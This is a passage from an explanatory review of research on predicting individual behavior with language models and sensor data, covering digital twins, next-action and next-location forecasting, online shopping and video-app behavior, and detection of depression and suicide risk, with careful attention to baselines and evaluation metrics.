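These gaps somewhat overstate the problem, because a person's own answers also change over time. In the original dataset, a person's answers two weeks apart differed by about 0.18 on the same measure, though the questions were different. As with personality scores, when predictions correlate with real answers at 0.2, the best ones vary only a fifth as much as those answers. Low variation can therefore be appropriate when guessing one person's answer, although it is a fault in a simulated population.

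Park and colleagues reply that richer data about each person reduces both problems. Their demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The richer data also raised the spread of the twins' answers from 70% to 87% of the spread among real people. Across eight kinds of distortion, including exaggerated links between people's attitudes and their ideology, it closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic twins and real people.

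Fine-tuning improved predictions further. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The model then got 75.2% of General Social Survey answers right and closed a median of 69.3% of the gap. With the same training but only demographics, it got 62.2% right and closed 28%, so it needed both the training and the detailed information about each person.

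This is good evidence that the distortions are not inevitable, but it applies only to questions that other participants have already answered, because a new question has no such answers to train on. Fine-tuning did not help the public twins in the same way. When Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 500 training samples, they got 69.6%, slightly less than the 71.7% from prompting alone. Park and two co-authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, although they collected the data before that.

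Twins can be more rational than the people they model, and neither richer data nor training has solved this problem. One classic problem in the public dataset describes a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. In Park's economic games, twins with full interviews and surveys were just as biased toward the choices that earn the most money as twins with only demographics. Fine-tuning made the twins too generous instead, and it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is involved. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behavior, such as everyday computer use.

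## Predicting what a person does next

Phones, video apps and online shops record what people do rather than what they say about themselves. Since 2025, several research groups have used such records to forecast what a person will do next. Most of these forecasts look seconds, minutes or hours ahead, although they can draw on weeks or months of history. Few of the studies tested either of two obvious baselines. One is the rule that a person will do what she usually does. The other is a recommender, a conventional program trained on many users' clicks to predict what each of them will watch, buy or visit.

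### Two minutes ahead on a phone

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whatever a person would do next on a screen. Their data came from 20 adults whose phones took screenshots continuously for four weeks in March and April 2021. A model that reads images turned the 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds. The task was to predict the next eight actions, about two minutes of phone use, from the previous 16.

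Their system, LongNAP, is built on a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and works in four steps.

1. The model reads the recent actions and writes a short note on what the person seems to be doing.
2. Software uses the note to search a memory of the same person's earlier actions and the model's earlier notes. It scores each entry by the words it shares with the new note, then multiplies the score by e^(−0.5 × age in days). An entry from yesterday keeps 61% of its score, and one from a week ago keeps 3%.
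3. The model reads the best matches, writes a second note and predicts eight actions.
4. During training, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash compares the predicted actions with what the person actually did and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The note from the best attempt goes into the memory.

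In the paper's example, a researcher has just read critical reviews of her own paper. LongNAP's memory contains notes that she puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and divides work among her coauthors. LongNAP predicts that she will look through her experiments and then message her coauthors on Slack.

The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each user on the first two weeks of that user's data and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP's average similarity score was 0.38. Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with the user's recent actions and some retrieved ones, scored 0.27, and the small model LongNAP is built on scored 0.21 with ordinary fine-tuning. About 17.1% of LongNAP's predicted sequences scored at least 0.5. When the researchers drew 20 predictions for each case and kept only the 10% of cases where the predictions agreed most, that share rose to 25.9%.

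The gain was smaller for people the model had not been trained on. A LongNAP model trained on ten people scored about 0.26 on five others, compared with 0.23 for Gemini, and it only tied Gemini on two of the five. Models trained on each of those five people's own data had averaged 0.38. Much of LongNAP's advantage therefore depends on training on the person it has to predict.

Unlike its competitors, LongNAP was also trained on scores from the same judge that marked the test. Without its written notes, it still scored 0.30 on five users, so the reasoning explains less than half of its lead over ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the rest may come from learning to match the judge's scoring. But two of the researchers also compared predictions themselves and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of the comparisons that included it, so matching the judge doesn't explain the whole improvement.

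### What a score of 0.5 looks like

The paper illustrates its scale with a computer user who switches between a cricket match and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments.

| Action | What the person did | Prediction scored 0.72 | Prediction scored 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the match, full screen | The same | Opened the match, clicked the player |
| 2 | Clicked a key moment | Skipped forward in the video | Went full screen |
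| 3 | Left full screen | The same | The same |
| 4 | Opened the dashboard's list of runs | Scrolled through the dashboard | Typed the dashboard's address in a new tab |
| 5 | Went back to the match, full screen | The same | Scrolled through charts |
| 6 | Left full screen | The same | Opened a table of results |
| 7 | Scrolled through the dashboard's charts | Clicked a chart | Opened a recommended YouTube video |
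| 8 | Kept scrolling | Opened a table of results | Scrolled through YouTube comments |

The prediction that scored 0.72 puts the person in the right place at every step and gets half the actions exactly right. The one that scored 0.52 correctly starts with cricket and moves to the dashboard, but misses the return to the match and ends in YouTube comments. An assistant that acted on this second prediction would open both useful and useless pages.

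Shaikh and colleagues wrote both of these predictions by hand to show what high scores mean. A real prediction for the same sequence scored 0.42. In it, the person opened the match in full screen but then clicked a television channel's logo three times and never reached the dashboard. LongNAP's average score was lower, at 0.38.

Errors in the record also lower the scores. In a check on computer recordings, descriptions made from screenshots alone scored 0.60 for similarity to people's descriptions of the same actions. If the record is that rough, even an excellent forecast will often fail to match it.

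The study did not test a rule that repeats the person's recent or most common actions, which might do well for some users. One participant used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, its joint highest result, but Gemini scored 0.40 from the last 16 actions alone. Another participant looked at houses during the day and moved between social media apps at night. For this person, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.23. LongNAP therefore improved on Gemini most where behavior was more varied, though its highest scores came from repetitive users.

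### Likes, shares and purchases on Kuaishou

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, OmniBehavior, built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. It covers 200 people, chosen to represent different kinds of user, and their 2.12 million interactions from September to November 2025, including videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches.

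In each of the 6,000 tasks, a model predicts whether a user will like or share a video, how long she will watch it, or what she will write to customer service next. The model receives a short profile of the user, up to 32,000 tokens of her history, and a description of what she is currently seeing, such as the video's title, length and number of likes.

The overall score is a plain average of six different measures. Four are F1 scores for yes-or-no acts, one measures how close the predicted watching time was to the actual time, and one is Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating of predicted messages. The best overall score, 44.55, therefore doesn't mean the model predicted 44.55% of acts correctly.

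| | Likes, shares and other yes-or-no responses to videos (F1, %) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 50.21 | 56.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.05 | 44.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.86 | 41.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.85 | 40.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.54 | 39.07 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 23.30 | 37.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.42 | 37.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.29 | 36.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.84 | 36.48 |
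| GPT-4o | 27.88 | 36.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.09 | 32.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.26 | 32.11 |

Across videos, live streams, advertisements and shopping, 41 of the 44 F1 scores for yes-or-no acts were below 40%. These acts are rare, which makes a high F1 hard to reach. Users responded positively in about 9% of the video tasks. If a share p of the answers are "yes", always predicting "yes" gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

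which is about 16% for p = 0.09. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were hardly better than that. The human readers, three engineering graduates who could search the same histories, scored 50%, so the histories contain usable clues that the models missed.

The best evidence that the models learned something about individuals is that Qwen3-235B predicted less accurately when given another user's history. Its AUC was 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history, and 0.49 with another user's history.

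But a model could get an AUC like this just by learning which users like videos most often. Suppose that half of all users like 2% of the videos they see and the other half like 16%. Ranking every prediction by the user's own rate, and ignoring the videos, would give an AUC of 0.71 with all users pooled. DeMasi and colleagues' mood data had the same problem. Chen and colleagues did not test a rule based on each user's own rate or a trained recommender, which is the standard tool for this kind of prediction.

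For 66 users with very long records, raising the history limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve predictions. Giving Qwen3-235B summaries of the older history raised its average F1 from 21% to 24%, while retrieving similar past events lowered it slightly.

Extra history can both help and hurt prediction, as one user's record shows. The models had to predict an action that depended on the user's growing interest in a certain phone and its accessories. GPT-5.2 predicted it correctly from the latest five days, which contained only brief looks at accessories. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only once its input went back far enough to include searches for the phone and 24 minutes in a related live stream. Qwen3-235B was also correct with that input, but it got the answer wrong when given still older history, even though that history supported the correct answer.

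The researchers argue that long histories should matter, because when they traced 180 purchases and similar acts backward, over 60% had clues more than three days old. In one case, a person first searched for the brand Xiaomi 12 days before making a purchase. However, this method doesn't show how often the same clues appeared and no such act followed, and a forecaster has to deal with those cases too.

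### Too active and too alike

The models' most consistent error was predicting actions that people didn't take. Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, but the models greatly overestimated this rate. These false positives lower F1 even when a model finds every real like. If someone likes 9 of 100 videos and a model predicts 50 likes, including all nine, its precision is 18% and its F1 is 31%.

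In one example, a man over 50 watched a video about stone-ground flour to the end. Three hours later he was looking at a bag of stone-ground flour in the app's shop. Nine of the eleven models predicted he would add it to his cart, but he didn't. He had reached the product from his list of orders, so he may already have bought it.

The models also made users too similar. Chen and colleagues described behavior by how often a user did each of 19 things, such as liking or sharing. They then compared the typical distance between different stretches of one user's behavior with the typical distance between different users:

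ratio = distance within a user / distance between users.

The ratio of differences within a person over time to differences between people was about 0.29 for real users, so they resembled their own past much more than they resembled one another. For simulated users it was between 0.7 and 0.87, so two simulated people differed little more than one simulated person did from one time to another. As with personality scores, cautious predictions should vary less than real behavior does. But caution can't explain the excess of likes, because a cautious prediction about a rare act is usually "no".

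Training can reduce the bias. The same group's *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 9,881 examples from 200 other Kuaishou users. In each example, a larger model wrote reasoning from the user's profile and recent behavior to an answer. It predicted yes-or-no acts unaided, but the researchers gave it a rough range containing the true value for watching times, and the real message to explain for customer-service messages. They kept the reasoning only if its answer matched what the user did. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 30.82 to 41.40, above Claude Sonnet 4.5 but below Claude Opus 4.5. Without the reasoning, the same examples raised it only to 31.62. For advertisements, the model trained with the reasoning predicted fewer positive responses than before, and its F1 rose from 23% to 41%.

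These October 2026 results are the newest published scores on the test, but they include none of the strongest models of late 2026. The training and test users also came from the same three months, so the results don't show whether the improvement would last as the app and its users change.

### Buying and leaving

Shopping data show the same excess of activity. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 people. At each step, the model received the current page and all the shopper's earlier actions in that session, and had to predict the next click, search or exit. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the words of a search.

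The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the person's exact next action 11.86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B reached 17.26% after fine-tuning on other sessions, with reasoning that another model had written for each action. On a smaller dataset of 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 got 21.28% of actions right and the fine-tuned model got 35.14%. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since the same person might not type the same search twice.

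Predicting whether a session ends in a purchase is a simpler task. DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, had an F1 of 20.01% on it, and the fine-tuned Qwen had 33.86%. About 13.9% of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, always predicting a purchase would give an F1 of about 24%, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's but lower than the fine-tuned Qwen's.

The prompted models often kept shopping or bought something when the real person closed the window. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because developers tend to optimize and test models for completing tasks. Real shoppers were also messier. One searched for "tee conector", then corrected the spelling and searched again. The fine-tuned model predicted the correction, while Claude predicted a click on a product.

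The study didn't compare the models with a recommender or with a rule based on the shopper's earlier visits. The models didn't receive data on those visits either, so the results show how well a model can continue a session but are little evidence of how well it could predict what a customer with a long history would do.

### The next place, app or remark

Reported accuracy is much higher for movement. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), neural networks trained on people's trajectories often predict the next location correctly more than 80% to 90% of the time in urban datasets. The figure depends heavily on what counts as the next location. If a dataset records positions at regular intervals, a person's evening at home counts as many easy predictions.

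*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tests language models only on people who move during the afternoon being predicted, so predicting that everyone stays put can't succeed. The models see where a person has been up to 14:00 on a Monday and rank 100 places by how likely each is to be the next stop. Predicting that people go to their most usual next place is still a strong baseline. The test doesn't cover whether a person will go anywhere at all, which is one of the harder parts of a real forecast.

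*A Comparative Study of Demonstration Selection* (Nishida, Kawarada and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on predicting a person's next check-in, a visit that the person records in an app. With prompt examples selected by simple rules, the language models beat some fine-tuned models in certain cases. This is one of the few results in which a general model did better than one trained for the task.

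A correct prediction may be weak evidence that a model predicts better than a simple rule based on the person's habits. In an example from *Reasoning Over Space* (2026), a model correctly predicts that a user will go home next, because home is close and the user usually returns there in the afternoon. A rule that predicts "home" every afternoon would have made the same prediction.

Text on a phone's screen might reveal plans that location data can't. AWARE's *From prediction to explanation* describes an exploratory study that collected over 100 million on-screen words from 21 people in two weeks and used language models to predict the next app each person would open. The total is about 340,000 words per person per day, so much of the text was probably captured repeatedly. People open a few apps over and over, but AWARE's announcement reports no comparison with a rule that picks the app that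 usually follows the current one, so it doesn't show that the text improves on predictions from habit alone.

The evidence that a person's own history helps prediction is better for conversation. Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Say It*, recorded more than 1,000 hours of speech from 14 people who wore a smartwatch for seven to ten days. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the purpose of a person's next remark, such as asking a question or playing down a problem, but not its words. Their method extracts rules from the person's earlier conversations. One rule might be that she deflects when an authority figure challenges her, but not when a friend does. It then applies the rules that fit the current conversation.

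GPT-5 judged how well each prediction matched the purpose of the real remark. The average score was 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.502 with the whole history pasted into the prompt, and 0.463 with only the current conversation. Rules from a randomly chosen other participant scored 0.460, no better than the current conversation alone, so the gain came from information about the individual.

The paper also reports a much higher score, 0.858, for habits that participants said they wanted to change. This score covers only 912 moments where the method had matched one of its own rules, which are the moments most favorable to it. Predictions from the current conversation alone also scored higher at these moments than elsewhere, at 0.607. Samaradivakara and colleagues did not test a simple baseline that always predicts each person's most common kind of remark.

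*DRACULA* (2026) tested how well GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models could predict which actions a user would want an AI research assistant to carry out. At first they did little better than a coin toss. Here too, showing the models that user's past choices improved the predictions considerably. Most other information about the user added little.

### Routine and departures from it

Suppose a woman goes home after work on 80 evenings out of 100 and somewhere else on the other 20. The table compares a rule that always predicts "home" with two imaginary models that predict "home" or "elsewhere".

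| | Correct on the 80 evenings at home | Correct on the 20 evenings elsewhere | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "home" | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Cautious model | 76 | 5 | 81% |
| Bold model | 68 | 10 | 78% |

Always predicting "home" misses every evening spent elsewhere, just as predicting that voters will repeat their last vote misses everyone who switches. The bold model ranks last on overall accuracy, but it identifies half of the unusual evenings. It also wrongly predicts "elsewhere" on 12 evenings, so whether it is more useful depends on how much a false alarm matters.

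*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) tried to predict whether a person's next stop would be a new place or a familiar one. Always predicting a familiar place scores well because most stops are familiar, but it never identifies a visit to a new place. The study's models, fitted separately to each person, were far from perfect. One of the better predictors was whether the person had just been visiting new places, since such visits tend to come in bursts.

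Naming the new place is harder still. In research cited by *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* (2024), a survey of the field, 20% to 25% of people's destinations were places they had not visited before. A model that can choose only among a person's past locations will get all of those wrong, however long her history is. (A later section covers the theoretical limits on predicting movement.)

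Even a model with perfect probabilities will usually predict the habitual choice. Suppose it correctly gives the woman a 40% chance of going home tonight, half her usual chance, and a 6% chance of going to each of ten other places. She will probably go somewhere other than home, but home is still by far the best single guess. If she goes to the cinema, a test that scores only the top guess will count the prediction as an ordinary failure and give the model no credit for recognizing an unusual evening. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (2022) describes something similar in real models, whose wrong predictions occur when they give many places low and fairly equal scores.

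Digital traces often don't include the reason a person departs from routine. If a friend phones a woman at five on a Tuesday to suggest a film, her location history up to then looks like that of any other Tuesday. A model that could read her messages might do better, but only if the friend had written instead of calling.

Another difficulty with lasting changes is that a long history contains mostly the old routine. The people who read the Kuaishou histories also relied on what a user had done most often, and sometimes overlooked that she had since stopped doing it. For a while after such a change, each additional month of earlier history makes the outdated prediction look better supported.

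A more informative test would compare the model with a rule that always predicts the person's routine, and report results separately for acts that match the routine and acts that don't. The rule is always right about acts that match, so a model can at best equal it there. Any correct prediction about the other acts is an improvement, since the rule gets all of them wrong.

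## Predicting illness and crises from language and sensors

Someone who stops going out, sleeps badly and takes longer to answer friends may be getting depressed, and for over a decade researchers have tried to detect this from social media posts and phone data. Each study's conclusions depend on its label, the answer researchers check the model's predictions against.

### What the model has to match

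Some labels describe a text rather than its writer. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, includes a "depression prediction model" built on 1,058 Arabic tweets, half of which psychologists had marked as depressed. A model can match these labels without detecting whether the writers were ill. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) reports that, on public social media datasets, zero-shot language models are good at yes-or-no depression labels but struggle to grade severity.

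A questionnaire score is a more direct measure of a person's symptoms. The PHQ-4, which several studies below use, asks how often someone has had each of four symptoms in the past two weeks, two of depression and two of anxiety, and scores each answer from 0 to 3. The score measures what people are willing to report about their recent past.

A diagnosis appears in a medical record only if the person saw a doctor and the doctor recorded it. People who never seek treatment count as healthy, and the recorded date may be months after the illness began.

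Only a later event, such as a hospital admission or suicide attempt, tests a forecast. The 2025 review calls the literature on predicting depression considerably smaller than that on diagnosing it, and its section on prediction is where the Arabic tweets appear. (Later sections cover disease forecasts from medical histories, and the false alarms that come with predicting suicide.)

The word "risk" often blurs these differences. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026), 180 people described a past experience of suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet rated how serious each case was. The models' ratings agreed substantially with the participants' own ratings of the danger they had been in, though less well for suicidality. The study did not aim to predict future outcomes, and it excluded anyone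 currently in crisis.

### Facebook posts and medical records

The best-known study that used a diagnosis as its label, *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018), predates modern language models. Researchers approached 11,224 emergency patients at an American city hospital and obtained both medical records and Facebook data for 1,175. They compared 114 patients whose records showed depression with 569 whose records did not. For each depressed patient, they used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, and they applied the same cutoff date to five randomly chosen controls.

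A regression on words, phrases and topics, similar to the open-vocabulary models described earlier, reached an AUC of 0.69. Age, sex and race gave 0.57, and how much and how often people posted gave 0.59. Adding these measures to the regression did not improve its predictions.

To see how early posts could predict depression, the researchers took 307 patients who had posted in each of seven six-month windows. Posts from the six months before the diagnosis, excluding the final day, gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62, which the paper describes as prediction about three months in advance. Only 56 of the 307 patients were depressed, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way.

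The rise in AUC as the diagnosis approaches is consistent with the posts reflecting a developing illness. But the diagnosis date marks when someone first recorded depression, not when it began, and the entry could even refer to a past episode that the patient mentioned. Some patients were probably already depressed when they wrote the posts. For these patients, the model would have detected the illness before the hospital did, which could be very useful, but it would not have forecast who was going to fall ill.

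Contact with doctors may also have contributed. One of the strongest markers of depression was a topic made up of words like "hospital", "pain" and "surgery", and people who frequently see doctors have more chances to be diagnosed with anything. The researchers also removed 76 possible controls who had related diagnoses or took antidepressants, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a clinic. The abstract's claim that the model roughly matched screening questionnaires relies on questionnaire results from a different study, of 1,551 elderly adults.

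*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* later reported that Facebook activity could distinguish people with schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalization. A first hospitalization, like a first diagnosis, can come long after symptoms begin.

When the outcome is a questionnaire score, posts may add little predictive power beyond demographics. In *Head versus heart*, predictions of depression scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual scores when based on Facebook language, 0.25 when based on age and gender, and 0.32 when based on all three.

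Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, extended the method to 21 groups of conditions in 999 patients. Both studies used the same 949,530 Facebook updates, so they are not independent. Language predicted all 21 conditions better than chance. It predicted 10 of them better than age, sex and race did, and adding it to those demographics improved prediction for 18. The AUC was 0.79 for pregnancy (among women), 0.74 for diabetes, 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses.

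Merchant and colleagues used each patient's whole timeline, including anything written after the diagnosis. Pregnancy is therefore easy to identify in a woman who posts about it, and none of these figures is evidence that posts can predict a diagnosis in advance. Some of the markers may also be specific to this hospital's patients. The quarter of patients who used words like "god", "family" and "pray" most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used them least. But only 49 patients had diabetes, and the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 3 to infinity, presumably because some of the random resamples used to calculate it had no patients with diabetes in the lowest quarter.

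### What patients write and say in clinics

Recent studies with language models mostly use text written at a clinic's request, with a questionnaire as the label. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 1,064 young psychiatric patients in Seoul who had each completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. GPT-4o, given no examples, used the sentences about the self to detect at least moderate depression with an AUC of 0.72 and a high level of suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.73. A conventional classifier using text embeddings did better for depression, with an AUC of 0.84 on a held-out fifth of the patients.

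GPT-4o's accuracy for depression was 81.4%, but 76.1% of these patients were depressed, so calling everyone depressed would have been nearly as accurate. Because the model answered only yes or no, its AUC is simply the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and one can work out both:

sensitivity + specificity = 2 × 0.720

0.761 × sensitivity + 0.239 × specificity = 0.814.

GPT-4o's sensitivity for depression works out to about 90% and its specificity to about 54%. It identified about nine in ten depressed patients, but also flagged almost half of the others. It did relatively better on suicidal thoughts, with an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 53.3% for always giving the more common answer.

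"High risk of suicide" here means a score of 15 or more on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. Nobody followed the patients to see who later attempted suicide. The benefit to a clinic is also unclear, since the sentence test has 50 items and the depression questionnaires have only 20 or 21. Patients might reveal something in the sentences that they hide on a questionnaire, but a study that treats questionnaire scores as the correct answers can't show that.

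*Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* (Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models could predict, from 100 interview transcripts, which of eight depressive symptoms each person had. GPT-4o was right 75.9% of the time on average, but its Matthews correlation coefficient, the standard correlation applied to yes-or-no answers, was only 0.25. Most people lack most of the symptoms, so a model can be right about three-quarters of the time even if it is poor at identifying those who have them. For moving unusually slowly or restlessly, five of the seven models had a coefficient of zero or below.

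A model's performance can also look better when only its most confident predictions are counted. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.789 for predicting depression from personal narratives, and 0.904 for the cases in which the model was more than 95% confident. A clinic could use the confident predictions but would still have to assess everyone else.

### What teenagers type

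In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) recorded teenagers' everyday typing in all their apps, with their agreement. The two main groups, of 208 and 257 teenagers at raised risk of suicide, produced more than six million entries, such as messages and web searches.

The researchers first tested whether software could find entries that mentioned suicide. Trained readers labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants and found 749 (0.44%) that did. The researchers compared a word list they had adapted to teenage slang with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which was given a few examples in its prompt.

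| | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The list and the language model both missed about one relevant entry in seven, but the language model raised many more false alarms. A stronger or fine-tuned model might well beat the list. In a younger, lower-risk group, only 0.06% of entries mentioned suicide, and the list's F1 fell to 0.40.

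The list was better at finding entries about suicide than entries by people who were currently suicidal. It flagged 8,247 entries in one of the main groups, and staff read them all. About 53% concerned suicide. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (for "kill myself"), and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behavior. So roughly 8% of flagged entries were the kind that would most worry a clinician. GPT-4o mini identified genuine, current, first-person statements among the flagged entries with 65% sensitivity and 34% precision.

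Still, the odds that an entry would be flagged were about a third higher for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior than for those without one. When GPT-4o mini filtered the flagged entries, the odds ratio rose from 1.33 to 2.70 in one group and from 1.35 to 2.38 in the other. Jokes about suicide were equally common whether or not the writer had such a history.

These comparisons use each teenager's history and the suicidal thoughts reported at the start of the study, not later attempts, so they don't establish that the language came before a crisis. Bloom and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether any kind of suicidal language predicts a crisis in the following days or weeks. A person may also have a crisis without typing anything about suicide, and teenagers who know that software is monitoring them may change their words or switch apps.

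### What private messages leave out

The keyboard recordings contain only one side of each conversation, but *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, November 2026) used both sides. Eighty American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behavior donated their Instagram direct messages, about 2.4 million in all. The study tested how well ten open-weight reasoning models could predict each teenager's scores on eight questionnaires, using only messages from the 30 days the questionnaires covered.

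The table gives results for the best of the four methods, in which the models searched the messages for everyday phrasings of each question. Closeness is 100% minus the average error, measured as a percentage of the scale.

| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers online | 91.6% | 0.27 |
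| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 73.9% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.14 |
| Support from friends and followers | 69.4% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.23 |

The models had some success predicting things that happen in messages, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. They did no better than chance at telling teenagers apart by how they felt about their social lives. (With about 80 participants, even a correlation of −0.23 is barely distinguishable from zero.) As with the digital twins described earlier, how close predictions come to the actual values is a poor guide to how well they tell people apart. Predictions about comparing oneself with others were slightly closer than those about mental health conversations, yet they ranked the teenagers slightly worse than chance.

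Ding and colleagues also examined 204 of the models' written chains of reasoning. When reasoning about support, the models most often cited messages offering comfort or help, and they often treated these as proof that the teenager felt supported. But a teenager who received a kind message may not have believed it, or may have wanted support from somebody else.

The paper attributes this to a limit on what messages can reveal, which a better model would not overcome. That is plausible for feelings a teenager never expresses, but the study can't fully rule out two other explanations. The models had to run inside a secure system, which excluded the strongest ones available. The questionnaires also covered social media in general, while the archives contained only Instagram messages, so a teenager might have been getting support in another app. None of the eight questionnaires measured depression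 itself.

### From phone sensors to a mood estimate

Phone sensors collect data even when a person writes nothing, a method researchers call passive sensing. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical procedure.

1. An app records location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices around the clock, while a wristband records steps and sleep.
2. Software turns each day into a list of numbers, called features, such as distance traveled, time at home, phone unlocks, minutes of calls and hours asleep. It calculates them for the whole day, for each quarter of the day, and over the past one or two weeks.
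3. It adds a version of each feature on the person's own scale, by subtracting her median and dividing by the gap between her 5th and 95th percentiles. Where data are missing, as about 14.5% of the location features are, it can fill in a median.
4. The researchers pair each questionnaire with the 28 days of features before it, and train a model to estimate whether the score is above a cut-off.

One widely used feature, location entropy, measures how evenly a person divides her time between places. If p is the share of the day spent at each place, the entropy is

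−Σ p ln(p).

Location entropy, a measure of how evenly a person's time is spread across places, is 0 for a day spent entirely at home and 0.69 for a day split equally between home and campus. A low value might be a sign of depression, or the person might have stayed home to study for an exam the next morning.

The third step matters because the same number means different things for different people. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that use cancer survivors' sensor data, gives the example of 500 steps, which may be normal for one user and a bad sign for another.

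Predicting a relapse involves the same steps with a different label, but relapses are rare and samples are small. CrossCheck, a study of warning signs of psychotic relapse, had 34 participants over two years, according to Xu and colleagues.

### The same method in another year

StudentLife, the study that started much of this work, followed 48 students for ten weeks. According to *PULSE*, it showed that behavior recorded by phones was associated with depression, stress and academic performance. *Automatically Assessing Students Performance with Smartphone Data* (2022) reports that the same team later built a regression model to predict students' grades. An association among 48 students at one college justifies building a model, but it doesn't show that the model would work on anyone else.

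GLOBEM tested this directly with data from 497 students at one American university over four spring terms from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part more than once, so the data cover 705 person-years. Xu and colleagues ran 18 algorithms, including nine that earlier studies had proposed for detecting depression, to identify students whose questionnaire scores showed at least mild symptoms. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 when every student gets the same prediction.

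| Test | Best algorithm in this test | Algorithm that did best within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Later weeks of the same year, same students | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| A year left out of training | 0.547 | 0.502 |
| From before the pandemic to after it began, and the reverse | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| Returning students in a different year | 0.573 | 0.494 |

The algorithm that did best within a year was no better than guessing in a new year, even for students in its training data. The pandemic explains part of this, since daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020. Another cause is probably that a model tested within the same year can identify individual students. In a separate experiment, a simple model trained on 50 days from each of 705 person-years matched a new day to the correct person-year 46% of the time. A model that can do this can also learn which students usually report symptoms and predict the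 same for them a few weeks later.

Individual features also correlated weakly with depression. The strongest, such as recent sleep duration and unlocking the phone at night, had correlations only slightly above 0.1 in magnitude.

Transferring models between populations has been just as hard. *PULSE* cites a study that found that models inferred mood poorly across countries, though models adapted to a particular country could do much better.

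### Differences between people and changes in one person

A doctor who wants to know which patients to call in needs a model that finds differences between people. A doctor watching one patient for a relapse needs a model that detects changes in that patient. To separate the two, write person i's score at time t as

score(i, t) = average(i) + deviation(i, t).

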